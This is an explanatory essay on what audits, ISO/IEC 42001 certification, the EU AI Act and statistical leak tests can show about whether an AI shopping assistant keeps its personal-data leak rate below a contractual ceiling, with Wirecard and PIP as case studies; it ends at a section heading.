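The rules distinguish the thing being examined, the "underlying subject matter", from what somebody reports about it, the "subject matter information". Suppose the developer runs 20,000 test conversations, finds leaks in 10 and reports a leak rate of 1 in 2,000. The underlying subject matter is the assistant's behaviour, and the subject matter information is the reported rate. Either can be faulty without the other. If the assistant actually leaked only four times, its leak rate was below the ceiling but the report is wrong. If it leaked 30 times and the developer reported 30, the report is accurate but the assistant failed the requirement.

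Criteria are the benchmarks used to turn behaviour into a reported result. Here they include the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 and the rules for deciding what counts as a leak. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A rule that counts only postal addresses is incomplete if the retailer also cares about telephone numbers. A rule that counts only "serious" leaks is unreliable, because two auditors could apply it to the same log and get different totals. A rule that lets the developer discard "unrealistic" conversations after seeing the results isn't neutral.

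Auditors can presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. They can't presume this of a counting rule that a developer writes itself, so they have to assess the rule, and ideally the retailer should agree to it. The exact use also matters. At the ICAEW conference, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, argued that nobody can evaluate a system properly without knowing precisely where an organisation will use it. He described the evaluations in OpenAI's published system cards as useful but very generic.

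An auditor should turn down the work if the criteria are unsuitable, or if the client restricts access so heavily that the auditor doesn't expect to reach a conclusion.

### Attestation, direct engagements and services without a conclusion

In an attestation engagement, the developer measures and reports the leak rate, and the auditor judges whether the report is materially accurate. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the rate, perhaps by running new test conversations, and reports the result.

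A direct engagement relies less on the developer's choices. An auditor who writes new test conversations may find ways of extracting data that the developer never tried. However, no independent party has then checked the auditor's own measurement. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013) records that some commenters on a draft of ISAE 3000 doubted whether auditors could be independent at all in direct engagements, since auditors produce the information and may help choose the criteria.

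The board first tried to cover both kinds of engagement in one standard. It found the result too complex, and public-sector auditors objected that ideas such as "misstatement" did not fit how they carried out direct engagements. The final version is therefore written for attestation, though auditors may adapt it for direct engagements. When an outside laboratory tests a model and publishes its own figures, its work is closer to a direct engagement, so the standard is less useful to it. The developer can't turn this work into an attestation engagement afterwards by adopting the laboratory's figures as its own.

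An agreed-upon procedures engagement can look like an audit, but it doesn't produce an audit conclusion. The client and the accountant agree on specific steps, and the accountant reports the results. For example, the accountant might report rereading 500 conversations that the leak detector had passed and finding no personal data. The retailer then has to work out what this means. If the detector had missed ten leaks among the 20,000 conversations, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about 78% of the time. An auditor is responsible for deciding how many conversations to read, and has to do more work if something unexpected turns up.

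In a consulting engagement, an expert might look for leaks and recommend fixes, generally for the developer's use only. That could protect shoppers better than an audit would, especially if the developer acts on the advice. But the retailer receives no independent conclusion about whether the reported leak rate is accurate.

### Misstatement and materiality

A misstatement is a difference between what the developer reported and what it should have reported under the criteria. It can be accidental or deliberate, and it can be in the numbers or in the words. Omissions count as well. Suppose the developer ran a second test in which users pretended to be couriers, found a leak rate of 1 in 300, and left this test out of its report. If the criteria cover such requests, the report would be misstated even if every number in it were correct.

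Auditors object to a misstatement if it is material, meaning that one could reasonably expect it to influence the intended users' decisions. The retailer would hardly care if the true count were 11 leaks instead of 10, but it would care if the count were 20, because the rate would then be 1 in 1,000 and no longer below the ceiling.

Small errors can also add up. Perhaps staff ignored four leaks of first names, the detector missed three more leaks, and somebody deleted three conversations that contained leaks as duplicates. None of these errors alone would bring the rate up to the ceiling, but together they raise the count from 10 to 20. Auditors therefore often plan their work to find errors smaller than the material amount.

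Materiality also depends on judgement. ISAE 3000 gives the example of an organisation that complies with nine provisions of a law but breaches a tenth. Whether it complies with the law as a whole depends partly on how important the tenth provision is. Intent matters too, because if an employee deliberately deleted one leak from the log, an auditor would have good reason to distrust the rest, even though the deletion would barely change the rate.

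When auditors judge materiality, they normally consider the needs of users as a group. For a shopper hiding from a violent former partner, one leaked address could be a disaster. That shopper can't rely much on a conclusion that the report is accurate "in all material respects", because the auditor set the threshold with the retailer's decision in mind.

### Evidence, and what went wrong at Wirecard

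An auditor needs evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. If the evidence is of poor quality, gathering more of it may not make up for that.

According to ISAE 3000, evidence is usually more reliable if it comes from outside the organisation, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is a document rather than a spoken statement. Internal records are more reliable when the controls over them work well. There are exceptions, since an outside source may be ignorant or biased. Auditors must also ask managers to confirm in writing that they have handed over all the relevant information, but such confirmations are never enough on their own.

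The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, illustrates the difference between sufficient and appropriate evidence. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Wirecard became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts without reservations for nearly a decade.

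Wirecard claimed to have large amounts of cash at a bank in Singapore. The Irish Times (2024) reported that its auditor, EY, did not ask this bank for crucial account information for several years. A review for the German parliament found that EY had relied on executives' verbal assurances about several key questions. According to Fortune (2020), the bank, OCBC, later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account (one that holds money on behalf of others) there. In 2019 Wirecard said that the balances had moved to the Philippines, and EY saw statements for accounts there. KPMG, another accounting firm, carried out a special audit and could not confirm that the money existed.

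A bank statement is normally stronger evidence than an executive's word because it is a document, but its value depends on where the auditor got it. If the client supplies the statement, the auditor still relies on the client's honesty, and does so much less if they ask the bank directly. EY repeated weak checks every year, which gave it more evidence but did not make that evidence more appropriate.

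Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest entities, such as listed companies. The regulator could not legally name the firm, but newspapers identified it as EY. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that the regulator called EY's opinions "objectively inaccurate". People familiar with the investigation told the Financial Times that the regulator considered the audits at least negligent but had not established criminal intent. EY accepted the penalties but disagreed with some of the findings.

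The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, continues. Braun denies guilt and argues that the business with outside partners was real and that others diverted the profits. In September 2026 the presiding judge said that the court had found no indication that this business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the expected date of the verdict. The judge has also criticised EY in court, saying that the affair would have come to light more than a year earlier if EY had acted differently, as it could have.

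One scandal shows that an experienced firm can accept poor evidence for years, even when asking a bank for a balance is a standard procedure, but it can't show how often this happens. The IAASB is now revising the rules for such requests. Its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that auditors increasingly send the requests electronically, and therefore need to control the process and verify that each reply comes from the right third party. The board planned to review a draft in December 2026 and open a consultation in February 2027 (IAASB, 2026).

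A financial auditor can check a company's cash against the bank's own records, but usually nobody outside the developer has a full record of an AI assistant's leaks. A test log that the developer exports and sends to the auditor is rather like a bank statement supplied by the client. The auditor could get better evidence by running tests on the deployed assistant, or by comparing the developer's log with the retailer's complaints and the hosting company's server records.

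### Reasonable and limited assurance

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk, but must still do enough to raise users' confidence meaningfully.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
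|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess the risks of material misstatement and examine the developer's controls over the reported rate | Identify where a material misstatement is likely and consider how the developer produced the rate |
| Possible work on the leak rate | Check who can edit the test log, test the detector and reread thousands of conversations | Interview the test team, compare the rate with those of earlier versions and reread a few hundred conversations |
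| If something looks wrong | Reassess the risks and change the planned work | Do extra work until it is clear whether the report is materially misstated |
| Sample conclusion | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that its assistant revealed another customer's personal data in 10 of 20,000 test conversations is fairly stated in all material respects." | "On the basis of our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer's statement that its assistant revealed another customer's personal data in 10 of 20,000 test conversations is materially misstated." |

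The limited conclusion describes what the auditor noticed, but readers can easily mistake it for a weaker statement that the figure is right. Somebody who had barely looked could say the same, so the auditor has to summarise the work, usually in more detail than for reasonable assurance, and warn readers that the level of assurance is substantially lower. The work behind a limited conclusion can range from just enough to make it meaningful to almost enough for reasonable assurance.

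The criteria and the threshold for materiality are the same at both levels of assurance. A count of 20 leaks matters as much to the retailer under limited assurance, but the auditor is less likely to discover it. Even in a limited engagement, the auditor may need to do more work when a result is close to a threshold. ISAE 3000 gives the example of a test that finds a 9% error rate where the criteria permit 10%.

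When the IAASB revised the standard, some commenters wanted it to describe the two levels as "high" and "moderate". IAASB staff explain that the board declined because neither it nor auditors could state precise levels of assurance for such a wide range of subjects. (The proposed AI Assurance Levels for leading developers have four grades.)

An auditor who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance instead. If the developer refuses to provide part of the log, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion, which approves the report "except for" the affected part. If the gap could affect the whole result, the auditor can decline to give a conclusion, called a disclaimer, or withdraw where the law allows it. An auditor gives an adverse conclusion when there is enough evidence and it shows that the report is seriously wrong.

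Both sample conclusions concern a test that has already taken place, but the developer's original claim also covers the period until the next model change. That part of the claim is a forecast. An auditor can conclude that the developer prepared it properly, but not that it will come true.

### The audit risk model

The risk that an auditor approves a materially misstated report is called engagement risk, or audit risk in the case of company accounts. It has three components. Inherent risk is the chance of a material misstatement before any internal checks. Control risk is the chance that the developer's own checks fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it as well. Auditors often combine them in a formula:

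audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the audit firm wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. It cautiously assumes that the developer's first count of leaks is certain to be materially wrong, so inherent risk is 100%. It estimates that the developer's review would miss half of such errors, so control risk is 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 10%, because 100% × 50% × 10% = 5%. This means the auditor can miss at most one in ten of the material misstatements that got past the developer's review.

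If the auditor learns that the developer never carried out its review, control risk rises to 100% and the permitted detection risk falls to 5%. Suppose, for example, that the detector missed ten leaks among the 20,000 test conversations. If the auditor rereads a random sample and recognises every leak in it, about 4,100 conversations give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and about 5,200 give a 95% chance. After rereading only 1,000, the auditor would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Finding one missed leak would be a reason to read more, though it would not prove that the reported rate was materially wrong.

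The formula makes the result look more precise than it is, because nobody can know that the developer's review misses exactly half of all errors. ISAE 3000 describes the three components without multiplying them, and treats assessing risk as a matter of professional judgement, not precise measurement.

The multiplication can also mislead when the checks share a weakness. The 10% has to be the auditor's miss rate for errors the developer has already missed, which may be the hardest to find. If the developer and the auditor use the same leak detector, both could miss an unusually worded address. Fraud causes a similar problem, because senior managers may be able to override the controls meant to catch a false figure.

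### How much a clean opinion should raise confidence

Audit risk in the formula is the chance, before the audit, that a report will be misstated and the misstatement will go undetected. A retailer that has received a clean opinion wants to know instead how likely the claim is to be accurate, given that the auditor approved it. That probability depends on what share of claims are accurate to begin with and how often the auditor flags the false ones.

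For illustration, suppose 80 out of 100 similar claims are accurate and 20 are false. An auditor correctly flags 70% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones. Of the 80 accurate claims, 76 get a clean opinion, and so do 6 of the 20 false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a claim with a clean opinion is accurate is:

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 93%

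A less effective auditor might flag only 20% of the false claims and make the same number of mistakes about accurate ones.

| Out of 100 claims | Auditor flags 70% of false claims | Auditor flags 20% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims with a clean opinion | 76 | 76 |
| False claims with a clean opinion | 6 | 16 |
| Chance that a claim with a clean opinion is accurate | 93% | 83% |
| Chance that a flagged claim is false | 78% | 50% |

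The retailer was 80% confident before the audit. A clean opinion from the better auditor raises this to 93%, while one from the other auditor raises it only to about 83%. The two opinions may be worded identically, so the retailer can't tell from the opinion alone how much more confident to be. It would need to know how the auditor did the work and, ideally, how often that auditor catches errors.

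Confidence after an audit also depends on what share of claims are accurate to begin with. If only half were, a clean opinion from the better auditor would give 76% confidence, and one from the weaker auditor 54%. The retailer can therefore be less confident in a doubtful claim that has passed a good audit than in a typical unaudited claim from the first example.

All of these percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that developers who expect an audit may count their leaks more carefully. Audits could therefore increase the share of accurate claims even if auditors catch few of the false ones. However, a developer has less reason to count carefully if it knows its auditor rarely finds errors.

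### Accurate claims about weak requirements

The ceiling allows 49 leaks in a month with 50,000 requests. Even an auditor who was always right about the leak rate would not show that this ceiling is low enough. Whether a claim is accurate and whether the requirement behind it is adequate need separate conclusions.

ISAE 3000 gives auditors some reason to look beyond the reported number. They must consider whether the criteria help users make decisions, who chose them, and whether the client left more important but less favourable results out of the report. These checks might expose a developer that reports on addresses but not on payment details. They help less when a weak requirement comes from a law or a recognised standard, since auditors normally presume that such criteria are suitable.

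The wording of the conclusion can also hide a failure. If the developer admits that the assistant has breached the contract, and the terms of the engagement require a conclusion on that statement, the auditor can give a clean conclusion. The auditor must then add a paragraph drawing attention to the breach, but a customer who sees only "clean audit opinion" in an advertisement could easily miss it.

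An auditor may give several conclusions in one report, with different levels of assurance. For the assistant, one could give reasonable assurance that the leak rate is accurate, and another could give limited assurance that the ceiling meets a data-protection regulator's guidance. The second conclusion needs its own criteria, because "low enough to be acceptable" is too vague for an auditor to check. If no law, standard or contract defines "acceptable" more precisely, the retailer has to decide whether it is willing to expose its customers to 49 leaks a month.

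## What a quality management certificate shows about an AI system

Instead of an audited leak rate, the developer may send the retailer a certificate stating that its AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI), which issues such certificates, said at the ICAEW conference that certification covers the organisation, while testing covers products. He also called ISO/IEC 42001 the most widely used AI standard. The certificate is evidence about the assistant only if well-managed developers tend to produce assistants that meet their requirements.

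### Why a controlled process is evidence about a product

In a factory, it is fairly safe to infer the quality of a product from the process that made it. Suppose a machine fills 10,000 bottles at the same settings and staff weigh 50 of them. If all 50 are within the limits, most of the others probably are too, because the settings stayed the same. If somebody changed the settings at noon, the bottles weighed in the morning would be poor evidence about those filled in the afternoon.

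AI systems don't fit this pattern well. Copies of a model are identical, so a developer doesn't need careful process control to make the ten-thousandth copy behave like the first. The uncertainty is about each new version, which is more like a new design than another bottle. Staff can follow the same procedure for versions 7 and 8 and still get very different leak rates.

A developer's procedures are therefore useful mainly for stopping bad versions before release. Staff can follow the procedures and still release a bad version, for example if the assistant leaks when users write in Polish but the release test contains only English conversations. Staff might also skip the test when a deadline is close, or falsify its results. An auditor of the management system has a reasonable chance of noticing skipped tests and a smaller chance of noticing fraud, but may never notice the missing Polish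 conversations unless the developer's own risk assessment mentions other languages.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how auditors check it

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) cover an organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks them down into 159 audit questions.

To conform to the standard, the developer has to decide which activities its management system covers, adopt an AI policy, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It also has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct the causes of any failure to meet a requirement. An annex to the standard lists controls that the developer must consider. In a "statement of applicability", the developer records which controls it uses and why it left out the others.

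The risk assessment for the retailer's assistant would probably cover leaks of personal data, with a named person responsible and a plan for reducing the risk. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum leak rate. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one certified developer could allow a leak rate of up to 1 in 100 and another only 1 in 100,000.

A first certification audit has two stages. Auditors review the documents and judge whether the developer is ready, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. *Process Standards and Management Practices* (Alfaro-Serrano, 2019) describes the usual methods for standards of this kind: reading documents and process records, visiting sites and interviewing employees. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year.

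Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the developer released 40 versions of the assistant in the past year and staff skipped the leak test for four of them. An auditor who picks five release records at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. With 15 records, the chance falls to 14%. A good auditor would do better than random by choosing releases that staff rushed.

A developer may still get a certificate if the certifier finds that it skipped a test. Under the general rules for certifying management systems, the developer has to correct a major nonconformity before it can get a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only needs to accept a plan for correcting it.

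### What certifiers of AI management systems must do

The certifier's competence matters too. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certification bodies. Every auditor needs at least four years of full-time work experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing other management systems. A team leader normally needs experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three audits of information security management systems are accepted instead.

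One year of AI work is little experience for judging whether a leak test is sound. The certifier can partly make up for this by combining people with different skills, since the team as a whole has to understand data quality, bias, risk assessment and machine learning. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". Auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. The certifier may not outsource the work to another body. The developer still chooses and pays the certifier, however.

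Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any information, such as source code or raw data, as confidential. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access.

Audit length appears to depend partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems, judging by the annex headings in ISO's (2025) final draft. A small team whose assistant serves millions of shoppers might therefore start with a short audit, though the draft also provides for adjustments.

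Accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examine the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 gives these bodies common criteria for doing so. A retailer therefore has more reason to trust a certificate from an accredited certifier than one from a company that nobody has checked.

### What a certificate would establish about the leak rate

Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued under ISO's rules must state that it doesn't authorise labelling products, processes or services. A developer can advertise that its management system is certified, but not that its AI assistant is.

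| The retailer's question | What the certificate supports | What would answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does the certificate cover this assistant? | It depends on the scope the developer chose | The certificate's scope and the statement of applicability |
| Has the developer considered leaks of personal data? | Probably, if the assistant is within the scope | The risk assessment |
| Do staff test each version before release? | A procedure exists, and auditors found no uncorrected major failure in their sample | The test records for every release |
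| Is the leak rate below 1 in 1,000? | Only that somebody is supposed to be watching it | A leak test with enough realistic conversations |
| Is 1 in 1,000 low enough? | Nothing | A law, a regulator or the retailer's own judgement |

A certificate is weaker evidence that an assistant meets the ceiling on leaks if developers of leaky assistants often get one too. Suppose 80 of 100 similar assistants meet the ceiling. If 90% of their developers are certified, and so are 70% of the developers of the other 20, then 72 of the 86 certified developers have an assistant that meets the ceiling. A certificate would then raise the retailer's confidence from 80% to 84%. If only 30% of the developers of leaky assistants were certified, it would raise confidence to 92%. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

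Surve and colleagues tried to show how much conformity and assurance can differ. They invented a company, Meridian Robotics, wrote management records for it, and answered all 159 audit questions. The company conformed on 143, or 90%. They then scored each conforming practice on how well the company monitored it, improved it and coordinated it across different parts of the robots. Only 49 of the 143, or 34%, reached their "high assurance" category. Under other scoring rules, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

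The details are more informative than the percentages. Meridian had an independent emergency stop and had validated its robots' stopping distances, but nobody monitored how well its AI models performed in use. The company had also left its communication network out of the management system's scope, even though the network carried the stop commands. A customer who saw only the certificate would not know about either gap. Similarly, the retailer's developer could exclude from its management system's scope the software that controls which customer records the assistant can open.

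Because Meridian is fictional, its results can't show how common such gaps are in real companies. One analyst derived the questions, and nobody has tested whether a second assessor would give the same answers. Surve and colleagues also applied the method to the public record of an accident in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. They could answer only 51 of the questions, and found nonconformities in 50. Accident reports mostly describe what went wrong, so this doesn't show that the method would have found the problems beforehand.

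Surve and colleagues also use "assurance" in a weaker sense than the engineers do. Their score measures how mature a management practice looks in the audit records, and they acknowledge that it does not measure the technical security of the deployed system. A developer with a perfect score would still need to test how often its assistant leaks information.

### Whether certified organisations get better results

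ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies, but economists have studied older management standards for decades. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management systems, with similar ones that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived grew faster in sales and employment.

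However, a company can survive and grow even if its products don't meet their requirements. Certification can bring in customers who insist on a certificate, whether or not it improves the product. *The ISO 9000 Certification*, Javorcik and Sawada's study of Slovenian companies from 1987 to 2006, has the same limitation. It found that certification increased sales, exports and employment. Profits and labour productivity also rose, but only after a delay, and the productivity result was less robust.

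The other difficulty is selection, because well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification and might have outperformed others even without it. Researchers can match certified and uncertified companies on traits they can observe, such as size and industry, but not on how careful their managers are. Dick, Heras and Casadesús (2008), in *Shedding light on causation between ISO 9001 and improved business performance*, concluded that selection may explain a substantial part of the link between certification and business benefits.

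Alfaro-Serrano avoided this problem in Peru, where the government subsidised certification for companies whose applications scored above a threshold. Companies just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the subsidy. The subsidy raised the probability of certification by 65%. Three years later, the subsidised companies also scored 0.13 higher on an index of management practices that runs from 0 to 1, a difference equal to a third of the average score. They had improved at monitoring and setting targets, including in ways the standards did not require. Sales per worker also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant.

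This is good evidence that certification can change how a company works. It is less clear how much those changes improve what the company produces, which is what the retailer cares about.

Workplace safety is a closer comparison, because accident rates directly measure whether a safety management system works. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification and was 15% lower three years after it, so there was practically no further improvement. The adopters may have been safer from the start, or they may have improved while preparing for the certificate.

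American data suggest a larger effect. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification under the same standard. But they estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by a further 20%.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether certification makes workplaces safer, but both conclude that certified workplaces are safer on average. That may be enough for a customer choosing a supplier. The retailer doesn't need the certificate to have caused the developer's good habits, as long as developers with good habits are more likely to have one. But a regulator that wants to make certification compulsory needs it to cause improvement. Compulsory certification could also make the certificate less informative, because careless developers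 would have to get one too.

Even the Danish difference of about 15% is an average over hundreds of workplaces. If a similar difference held for leaks, an assistant that would otherwise leak in one of every 700 conversations would leak in about one of every 820, still above the ceiling.

### The PIP breast implants

These averages also hide rare cases in which a certified manufacturer sells a dangerous product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its approved documents. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court in Marseille convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, in 2013.

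Throughout this period PIP had a quality system certified by TÜV Rheinland, a German company that acted as a notified body, meaning an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products or manufacturers under EU law. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP could therefore hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived and show them documents about the approved gel.

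Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to find out. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim.

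French courts were harder on the certifier. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018. In 2021 appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris both found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it as well.

The auditors missed the fraud because almost everything they saw came from PIP, much as Wirecard's auditor relied on documents from Wirecard. An invoice from the gel supplier would have been harder to fake. EU rules on medical devices now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

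An AI developer could commit a similar fraud more easily, because it would have no physical materials to hide. Staff might run the release test on one version of the assistant and deploy a cheaper one that leaks more often. The test records would be genuine but describe the wrong version. An auditor could detect this by repeating part of the test, without warning, on the version deployed on the retailer's website.

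### Quality management in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes much of its structure from product-safety law of the kind that applied to PIP. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a documented quality management system. These are mostly systems for sensitive purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, or safety components of regulated products. The retailer's assistant would probably not count as high-risk. (General-purpose models have separate obligations and their own code of practice.)

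Article 17 is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about what the provider's procedures must cover. It requires procedures for design control, data management, risk management, changes to the system, monitoring after release, reporting serious incidents, and testing before, during and after development. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no numerical threshold for acceptable performance. Other articles require the system itself to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure.

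The Act has two main routes for checking conformity. Under Annex VI, the provider assesses itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements for the system, and checks that it designed and monitors the system as documented. No outsider has to review this before the system goes on sale. Most stand-alone high-risk systems take this route, including those that rank job applicants.

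Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It gets access to the training and test data, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. Afterwards, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again. This procedure goes well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, though unlike the medical device rules it doesn't require unannounced visits. The procedure applies mainly to biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, whose providers can choose self-assessment instead if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission has recognised by listing them in the EU's Official Journal.

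A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal obligations unless there is evidence to the contrary. European standards bodies are preparing prEN 18286, a quality management standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, and released the draft for public comment in October 2025. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a provider prepare, but an organisation largely sets its own objectives under that standard, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Even a full presumption of conformity with Article 17 would apply to the provider's management system and would not show that its AI system is accurate.

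None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported that the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The original date for stand-alone high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards bodies time to finish their work.

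### Versions that nobody has tested yet

The best argument for process evidence is that a release procedure, unlike a test result, still applies after the model changes. If the developer changes its assistant every six weeks, the procedure will cover about 26 versions during a three-year certificate. This is also why the AI Act requires a procedure for managing changes, because neither a regulator nor a notified body could examine every update.

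How much the procedure protects users depends on how consistently staff run the release test and how many bad versions it stops. Suppose one in five new versions leaks too often, and the test stops 90% of those without stopping any good ones. Of 100 new versions, the developer releases 80 good ones and 2 bad ones, so about 2% of released versions are bad, compared with 20% without testing. If staff skip the test for one version in ten, the share of bad releases rises to about 5%. If they always run the test but it stops only half of the bad versions, the share is 11%.

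A certification audit is reasonably good at detecting whether staff skip the test, but in this example the quality of the test matters more. The retailer could ask the developer to measure that quality, for example by preparing 20 versions that it knows leak too often, mixing them with ordinary ones, and counting how many its release procedure stops. Stopping 18 of the 20 would be much better evidence about next month's assistant than a certificate alone, provided the planted leaks resemble those real users would cause.

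## What tests of an AI system show about a requirement

A leak test measures the assistant itself, which a certificate does not. How much the result shows depends first on how many conversations the developer runs, and the developer must run many to show that the leak rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

### How many conversations the personal-data claim needs

The calculation starts from an assistant that only just breaks the requirement, with a true leak rate p of exactly 1 in 1,000. The chance that it gets through one conversation without leaking is 0.999, and the chance that it gets through n independent conversations is 0.999^n. The developer wants a test that this assistant would pass at most 5% of the time:

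(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 conversations without a leak. An assistant that leaks more often would be even less likely to pass.

If the developer wants to be able to pass with one leak, it has to add the probability of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

This raises n to about 4,740. The same method works for any number of leaks.

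| Leaks the test permits | Conversations needed for 95% confidence | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 14% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 18% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 21% |
| 10 | About 16,960 | 42% |
| 38 | About 49,800 | 82% |

The developer's result of 10 leaks in 20,000 conversations is therefore good enough, if the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones.

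The last column shows that a small test can fail an assistant that meets the requirement. An assistant that leaks once in 1,500 conversations is within the limit, but it would fail the shortest test 86% of the time. Its developer would need a test of about 50,000 conversations to have a good chance of showing that it meets the requirement. An assistant that leaks once in 50,000 conversations would pass the shortest test 94% of the time, so a small test is enough when the leak rate is far below the limit.

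The developer also has to choose the test before it sees any results. If it plans for 2,995 conversations, finds one leak and only then decides to continue to 4,740, the borderline assistant's chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%. Starting again after each failure is worse, because ten attempts give the borderline assistant a 40% chance of at least one clean run. A retailer that sees one clean run therefore needs to know how many runs the developer attempted.

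A 95% confidence level describes how often a borderline assistant would fail the test. It isn't the probability that this assistant meets the requirement, which also depends on what the retailer knew beforehand. If every leak rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely, 2,994 clean conversations would leave a 5% chance that the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher. But hardly anyone thinks a leak rate of 90% is as likely as one of 0.01%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information when an event hasn't happened yet, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If the last three versions all leaked too often, the retailer should run a larger test on the fourth.

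If n trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Doctors use this shortcut, known as the "rule of three", and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications. By this rule, a developer that finds no leaks in 100 conversations can rule out only leak rates above about 3 in 100.

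### Why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability

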